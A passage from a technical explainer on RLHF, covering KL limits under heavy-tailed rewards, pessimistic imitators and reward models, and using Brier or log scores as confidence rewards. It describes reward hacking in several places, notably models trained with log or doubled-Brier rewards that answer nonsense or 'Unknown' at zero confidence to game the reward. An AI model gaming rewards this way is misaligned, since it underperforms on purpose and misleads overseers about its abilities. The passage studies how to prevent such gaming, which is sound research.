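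KL limits are particularly weak when rewards have no upper bound. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) restates a 2024 result, known as catastrophic Goodhart, that if the reward has a heavy tail under the base model, some policies have an arbitrarily high average reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from that model. Suppose a one-in-a-million output has a mistaken reward of 1,000. Raising its probability to 1% adds 10 to the average reward and produces a KL divergence of 0.08 nats. If a one-in-a-trillion output has a mistaken reward of a million, raising its probability to 0.4% produces the same divergence but adds about 3,900. With a heavy tail, the gain at this divergence keeps growing as the outputs get rarer and their rewards get larger.

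A chi-squared limit of 100 would cap both gains at 10. In general, the average reward can rise by at most the square root of the product of the chi-squared divergence and the reward's variance under the base model. The paper proves a similar guarantee for limits based on Rényi divergence, provided the reward's tail falls off fast enough. The order-2 Rényi divergence is a function of the chi-squared divergence. Clipping the reward to a fixed range also keeps the average from growing without bound, but the first table shows that a flawed output can dominate even when the reward gap is only 1.

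These limits restrict good and bad rare outputs alike. If the right answer to a hard problem has a probability of one in a million under the base model, a chi-squared limit restricts it as much as a wrong answer with the same probability. A strict limit therefore does little harm if the base model already has good coverage of the answers people want, but a lot if its coverage is poor.

### Budgets for whole episodes

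Cohen and colleagues advise developers to think about the total KL divergence over an episode instead of the average per token. A fixed limit on the total doesn't loosen as texts get longer, whereas an allowance of 0.02 nats per token comes to about 5 nats over 256 tokens and 200 nats over 10,000. The larger amount would be enough to make almost any short pattern permanent.

It is still not safe by itself, since 10 nats was enough for the silent teacher. A budget of 10 nats can turn an output with a base probability of one in 22,000 into a certainty, and 20 nats can do the same for one in 485 million. If importance sampling can estimate how often the base model produces a known kind of bad output, the budget should be well below the negative natural logarithm of that rate. Useful changes also need some of the budget, and a long task may need a lot of it. A budget that resets with each conversation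 puts no limit on what an agent does over thousands of them.

### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues favour changing the imitator as a remedy. They build on a pessimistic imitator that Cohen, Hutter and Nanda proposed in 2022. It keeps every hypothesis about the demonstrator that is still reasonably probable, and assigns each action the lowest probability it has under any of them. Where the hypotheses disagree, these minimums add up to less than one, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator queries a person about what to do.

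In the earlier example, the demonstrator never does X under the first hypothesis, which has a weight of 99%, and does X half the time under the second. The lowest probability for X is zero and the lowest for not doing X is 50%, so the imitator asks for help the remaining half of the time.

The imitator drops a hypothesis when its weight falls below α times the combined weight of that hypothesis and all more probable ones. With α at 0.0004, it drops the second hypothesis after five demonstrated actions without X, and then stops asking. If the second hypothesis were true, there would be a 3% chance of five such actions in a row, which would make the imitator drop the truth. By the general theorem, the truth stays in the set forever with probability at least 1 − δ if α is below δ times the truth's initial weight. With δ at 5% and an initial weight of 1%, α must be below 0.0005, so 0.0004 is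 small enough.

As long as the true model of the demonstrator stays in the set, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the demonstrator does. Any agent within a given KL divergence of the imitator is therefore within the same divergence of the demonstrator. If the demonstrator would never do X, the imitator gives X zero probability, and so does any agent within a finite KL divergence of the imitator. In theory, this closes the gap in the original argument.

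One drawback is that the agent needs supervision. The cubes of its probabilities of asking for it are guaranteed to have a finite sum over all time, which rules out asking at a constant rate forever. But the probability at step t could still be one over the square root of t, in which case the agent would make about 2,000 requests in the first million steps and never stop entirely. Another drawback is that the agent cannot do anything its demonstrators never would, including things better than anything they would think of.

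Nobody knows how to build the pessimistic imitator at scale. An ensemble of networks might stand in for the set of hypotheses, but Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend this where a mistake could be catastrophic, unless there is a strong argument that the ensemble covers all the hypotheses that matter. No strictly proper loss would produce the imitator directly, because its output is a minimum over the hypotheses rather than an average.

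Recent work has had more practical success by making the reward model cautious instead. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) fine-tunes the reward model to give low estimates where it could be wrong. With that reward model, removing the KL penalty raised the policy's win rate from 36.0% to 40.8%, while its KL divergence rose from 11.6 to 114. With an ordinary reward model, the policy did much worse without the penalty. A large divergence is evidently not harmful if the reward model stays accurate on the outputs the policy learns to produce.

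*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) steers training toward flat regions, where small changes in the parameters have little effect, on the theory that reward models are more accurate there. This worked better than a KL penalty in a range of experiments, including some in which a language model graded mathematics and the policy could learn to exploit the grader. Both methods reduce the reward gap in the exponent, which, based on the first table, appears to help more than reducing e.

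### Does the base model's loss change the outcome?

The arithmetic implies that a model should be harder to exploit if its training loss leaves less overrated nonsense in the tail. No published experiment seems to have tested this directly, by training base models that differ only in their loss and then optimizing each against a reward with a known flaw. Three lines of work come close.

The comparison of empty translations comes closest to testing how the training loss affects this amplification. It applied the same search to models trained with different losses, and the difference was large. But the search maximized the model's own probability, not a separate reward. Entmax also changes the output function along with the loss, so the loss alone may not explain the difference.

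Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning*, fine-tuned models with many losses, including the (1 − p^a)/a family, then gave them all the same reinforcement learning on logic puzzles. The losses ranked differently after reinforcement learning than before it. For one 1.7-billion-parameter model, applying log loss only to tokens above a probability threshold gave the best results after fine-tuning but the worst after reinforcement learning, below even ordinary log loss. Discarding low-probability tokens may have removed behaviour needed for reinforcement learning, though Zhang and colleagues attribute such reversals to a mismatch between the fine-tuning data and the model's own outputs.

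Evidence from pretraining suggests that suppressing unlikely tokens can instead help reinforcement learning. In *Diversity or Precision?*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) pretrained models on 500 billion tokens with altered versions of log loss, then applied reinforcement learning on mathematics without a KL penalty. In a model with 10 billion parameters, the version that lowers the probability of every token outside the model's 100 most likely gave the best results after reinforcement learning. A version that kept predictions more spread out lost its variety early in reinforcement learning and did worse, even on the share of problems solved within 64 samples. Removing far-tail tokens may do little harm if few of them begin a useful solution, whereas Zhang and colleagues' threshold also discarded tokens that appeared in correct solutions.

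Both studies used rewards based on whether an answer was correct, so their main results show how well a model learns, not how easily a flawed reward can push it toward bad outputs. To test that directly, researchers could fine-tune copies of one base model with log loss, the Brier score and a mixture of the two, and plant a flaw in the reward, such as a bonus for a particular kind of nonsense. They could then estimate how often each model produces that nonsense before optimization, and record how many samples or nats it takes for the nonsense to dominate. If the arithmetic is right, the differences between losses should be large under best-of-n and small under a weak KL penalty.

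## Using a scoring rule as a reward without inviting gaming

Reinforcement learning on questions with checkable answers usually gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. This reward penalizes neither guessing nor claiming to be sure, so training tends to make models overconfident. One remedy is to have the model state a confidence with each answer and to add a proper score for that confidence to the reward.

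Unlike a weather forecaster, who can't change the weather, a model chooses the answer on which its confidence will be scored. It can get a perfect score by writing nonsense and stating a confidence of zero. For any given answer, a proper scoring rule gives the highest reward, on average, when the model states its true confidence, but it doesn't favor an answer that is likely to be right over nonsense.

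### What an honest answer earns

Suppose an answer has probability p of being right, and the model states p as its confidence. The correctness reward averages p. The Brier penalty is (1 − p)² if the answer is right and p² if it is wrong, which averages p(1 − p). The expected total is p − p(1 − p), or p², so an answer that is more likely to be right has a higher expected reward.

With the log score, the expected total reward is p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p). The table compares this reward with the Brier version and with one that doubles the Brier penalty.

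| Chance of being right | Brier | Doubled Brier | Log |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (deliberately wrong) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.01 | −0.08 | −0.23 |
| 27% | 0.07 | −0.12 | −0.31 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0 | −0.19 |
| 65% | 0.42 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| 80% | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.30 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Under the log reward, an honest answer with an even chance of being right earns −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer given with zero confidence earns 0. An honest attempt earns more than 0 on average only if its chance of being right is above about 65%. Under the doubled Brier reward, that threshold is 50%.

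The doubled version is easy to use by accident. The Brier loss defined earlier sums the squared error over all outcomes, so when the only outcomes are "right" and "wrong", it includes the same squared error twice. Subtracting that loss from a correctness reward of 1 gives the doubled version.

### When a reward can be gamed

*On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows that the slope of this expected reward at p is the reward for a right answer minus the reward for a wrong one, both at confidence p. For the Brier reward, the difference is 2p, which is never negative. For the log reward, it is 1 + ln(p/(1 − p)), which is negative when p is below 27%. Under the log reward, a model that honestly states a confidence of 10% gets −1.30 if it is right and −0.11 if it is wrong, because the log score penalizes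 outcomes the model considered unlikely.

The model can exploit any range in which the reward falls as accuracy rises. For example, if it has a 27% chance of being right on each of a set of questions, it can write nonsense on about two-thirds of them and state 9% confidence on all of them while staying perfectly calibrated.

In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) prove when a fixed bonus for correctness prevents gaming. The bonus must be at least the largest amount by which the score can penalize a right answer more than a wrong one at the same confidence. For the Brier score, that excess is 1 − 2p at confidence p, so a bonus of 1 is enough. The same calculation gives 1 for the spherical score. For the log score, the excess is ln((1 − p)/p), which has no upper limit, so no finite bonus is enough. Still, with a bonus of 10, giving up scores better than trying only when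 the chance of being right is below about one in 8,000.

Tan and colleagues work out the thresholds for a bonus of 1 and a penalty multiplied by k. The Brier reward is safe for any k up to 1. For larger k, the expected reward falls as accuracy p rises, until p reaches (k − 1)/(2k), and giving up earns more than trying until p reaches 1 − 1/k. With the log reward, the expected reward falls until p reaches 1/(1 + e^(1/k)), a threshold that is above zero for every k but shrinks very quickly as k falls.

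Setting the Brier weight below 1 may also help a model start to learn problems that it almost never solves. At a weight of 1, raising the chance of being right from 1% to 2% adds only 0.0003 to the expected reward, compared with 0.01 when the reward is for correctness alone. At a weight of one half, it adds about 0.005.

### Accuracy and calibration with a Brier reward

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open base model, to write its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what could be wrong, and a confidence between 0 and 1. One run used 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. The researchers removed one of the two necessary paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, so that low confidence was often appropriate. A second run used 15,000 mathematics problems.

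Calibration error here is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence. The unfamiliar tasks are question sets on other subjects or in other formats.

| Training | Accuracy, familiar | Calibration error, familiar | Accuracy, unfamiliar | Calibration error, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (HotpotQA comparison) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
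| HotpotQA, correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA, correctness and Brier | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| None (mathematics comparison) | 56.1% | 0.39 | 47.8% | 0.45 |
| Mathematics, correctness only | 72.9% | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.49 |
| Mathematics, correctness and Brier | 72.7% | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.25 |

Adding the Brier term barely reduced accuracy on familiar questions and removed most of the calibration error. On unfamiliar tasks, training for correctness alone worsened calibration, while the combined reward roughly halved the error. The remaining error of 0.21 means that stated confidence was still off by about 21 percentage points on average. When Damani and colleagues sampled several answers to the same unfamiliar question, the confidences in contradictory answers often added up to more than 1.

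The reward mattered more than the written analysis. Without the analysis, the HotpotQA model's calibration error on familiar questions rose from 0.03 to 0.09. Asking the correctness-only model for the same analysis reduced its error only from 0.37 to 0.34. A separate classifier trained to judge the correctness-only model's answers did nearly as well as the combined reward, but it requires running a second model of the same size. Its errors on unfamiliar tasks were 0.24 after training on HotpotQA and 0.27 after training on mathematics at best.

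The two parts of the reward can still conflict during training. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) proves that they do when a model is overconfident and its confident answers are right more often than its less confident ones. Reinforcing right answers then also reinforces confidence, which the model must reduce to become calibrated. Both rewards rose smoothly in Damani and colleagues' HotpotQA run, so the conflict didn't prevent progress in that case.

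### How often models exploit the flaw

Damani and colleagues tested the log reward on a guessing task. The model was given up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and had to predict the next draw, or it could answer −1 with zero confidence. The model trained with the log reward answered −1 almost every time, and its accuracy and calibration error were both 0. The model trained with the Brier reward had an accuracy of 34.4% and a calibration error of 0.02.

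On HotpotQA, they found no such collapse. Accuracy was 59.5% with the log reward and 62.1% with the Brier reward. However, these test questions came with all the necessary paragraphs, so they were unlikely to reveal a model that gives up only when information is missing.

Tan and colleagues found selective gaming on real questions. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen 2.5 3B, a smaller model, after training with each of five rewards. DeepMath is a set of mathematics problems. The HotpotQA questions have two paragraphs removed at random.

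| Reward | DeepMath, easy | HotpotQA, easy | HotpotQA, medium | HotpotQA, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 53.1% | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| With Brier | 51.1% | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| With doubled Brier | 0.0% | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| With log | 0.0% | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| With log, weight 0.19 | 53.3% | 62.7% | 42.0% | 20.9% |

With the doubled Brier reward, the model lost about a sixth of its accuracy on easy HotpotQA questions and more than half on hard ones, as expected if it had learned not to attempt questions it was unlikely to get right. Some of its answers were only "Unknown", with a confidence of 0. When Tan and colleagues dropped the correctness reward and kept only the log or Brier score, accuracy was close to zero on every dataset.

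The thresholds show when gaming would increase the reward, but not whether training will produce it. On hard problems from BigMath, another mathematics set, the model was right only about a third of the time, well below the 50% break-even point, yet the doubled Brier reward hardly changed its accuracy. Calibration measures can't reveal gaming, since a model that gives wrong answers with zero confidence is perfectly calibrated. Accuracy on hard questions and the share of answers with near-zero confidence are better warning signs. Overall accuracy can also miss the problem, because it may keep rising while the model stops producing real answers to hard questions.

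The last row of the table shows that a log reward can be safe in practice. At a weight of 0.19, higher accuracy lowers the expected reward only when confidence is below 1/203, and the model could not state a confidence below 1/202. By the same formula, any weight up to about 0.22 is safe if the lowest permitted confidence is 1%.

### A severe penalty that can't be gamed

Unbounded penalties can also be safe. For example, a quiz could give 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer, so that answering has a positive expected value only if the chance of being right is above t. Building on earlier work, Tan and colleagues combine many such quizzes with different values of t, and count a stated confidence as answering every quiz whose t is below it. Stating zero confidence means abstaining from all of them and earning 0, so a deliberately wrong answer never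 has a higher expected score than an honest attempt.

Apart from a constant bonus for correctness, every safe reward that varies smoothly with confidence is a combination of this kind. The ordinary Brier reward gives more weight to quizzes with low thresholds. Weighting all the quizzes equally gives a reward of c for a right answer with confidence c, and c + ln(1 − c) for a wrong one. At 99% confidence, a wrong answer loses 3.6 points instead of 0.98 under the Brier reward, and the penalty grows without limit as confidence approaches 1. This version has no penalty for being right with low confidence, which is what makes the ordinary log reward gameable.

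The equal-weight version isn't clearly better, though. On easy DeepMath problems, its accuracy was 33.1%, compared with 51.1% for the Brier reward. Its expected reward for a small chance of success is about half that of the Brier reward, which may have slowed learning, but Tan and colleagues did not isolate the cause.

They also describe how to set an abstention threshold deliberately, by subtracting from the reward for each outcome its value at the chosen confidence. With the Brier reward and a threshold of 50%, a wrong answer with zero confidence then gets the same reward, 0.25, as a right answer with full confidence. The threshold therefore works only if the model can't state a confidence below 50% and an explicit abstention gets 0.

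### Why a floor makes the log score improper

Developers often put a floor under the log score to avoid infinite penalties. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove in *ALPHABET* that this makes the score improper even when the model has no control over the outcome. Suppose an event has a true probability of 0.05%, and the score treats any probability below 0.1% as 0.1%. A forecast of zero then has a better expected score (−0.00345) than an honest forecast (−0.00395).

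The floor makes the scored probabilities add up to more than 1. The forecast of zero gets full credit of 1 when the event doesn't happen and credit for 0.1% when it does, for a total of 1.001. By the same calculation, a forecaster does better to state zero for any event with a true probability below about 0.27%, even though the floor is only 0.1%. The gain from ignoring rare outcomes grows with their number. If 100 outcomes each have a probability of 0.05%, giving all of that probability to the one common outcome improves the expected score by 0.049 nats, nearly a hundred times the gain in the example with one rare event.

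Limiting the probabilities the model can state avoids this. If forecasts must lie between 0.1% and 99.9%, the probabilities that the event will and won't happen always add up to 1, and the best forecast for an event rarer than 0.1% is 0.1%. The Brier score needs no such limit, and Ye and colleagues used it for their main experiments.

### When the model doesn't choose what is scored

If the question and the possible answers are fixed, as in forecasting an election, the model can't improve its score by answering wrongly. Any strictly proper score then rewards honest forecasts, and the log score has an advantage for rare events. Suppose a forecaster states 0.01% for events that happen 1% of the time. The Brier score penalizes this no more than stating 49% for events that happen half the time. Log loss penalizes the first error about 181 times as much as the second.

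*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) shows how this affects rankings. In its example, half the questions have a 5% chance of "yes" and half have a 50% chance. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but knows nothing about the even-odds questions has an average Brier score of about 0.125. One who knows nothing about the rare events but improves moderately on the even-odds questions gets a better score, about 0.10. Log loss would give them nearly equal scores, roughly 0.35 and 0.34, if the second forecaster is calibrated and equally sure on every even-odds question. The second forecaster would still rank higher, so anyone who cares about rare events should also report results on them separately.

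The comparison by Turtel and colleagues, described earlier, used fixed questions of this kind. On 965 held-out questions, the Brier-trained model was also the best at ranking events that happened above events that did not. The models generated different amounts of text during training, so the choice of reward may not explain every difference between them.

The training algorithm can undo properness too. GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method, compares several responses to the same question and usually divides their rewards by the standard deviation within the group. Ye and colleagues show that this division changes the forecast that training pushes the model toward, because the spread of scores depends on which outcome occurred. By their formula, if an event has a true probability of 90% and the model's forecasts cluster tightly around that figure, the division moves the target from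 90% to about 99%. In their experiments, removing the division improved both the log and Brier scores and left accuracy about the same. Damani and colleagues also omitted the division, as did Tan and colleagues.

### Matching the rule to the job

For a model that chooses its own answer, the Brier reward with a weight of at most 1 is the simplest safe choice. A log reward needs a small weight and a lower limit on confidence, and there is little evidence that its benefits justify the added complexity. In Damani and colleagues' HotpotQA comparison, the log reward was slightly worse than the Brier reward on both accuracy and calibration.

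Another option is to train for correctness first, then apply the confidence score only to the part of the response that analyzes and states confidence, which comes close to holding the answer fixed. When Damani and colleagues applied a Brier reward to whole responses without a correctness term, accuracy fell to zero. When they applied it only to the analysis and confidence, accuracy was 62.0% and calibration error was 0.08. They did not try the log score this way, but it should also give the model much less incentive to give up on answering correctly.

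For fixed answers, log scoring suits decisions that depend on small probabilities, provided the outcome labels are reliable. The Brier score works better when decisions depend on moderate probabilities, or when some labels are wrong and could produce enormous log penalties.

If the right answer is known for every training example, reinforcement learning may be unnecessary. In *Narrow Decision Models*, Antunes, Schmith and colleagues (2026) train a model to choose from a fixed list, such as the offices that could handle a court document. They show that sampling an option to which the model gives probability p, then rewarding it with 1 − p if it is right and −p if it is wrong, gives half the Brier gradient on average. Training directly on the Brier score has the same optimum without the sampling noise. They use log loss as the main term because it strongly corrects confident mistakes, and add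 a Brier term to limit the influence of mislabeled examples. Reinforcement learning remains useful when the only feedback is whether the chosen option was right.
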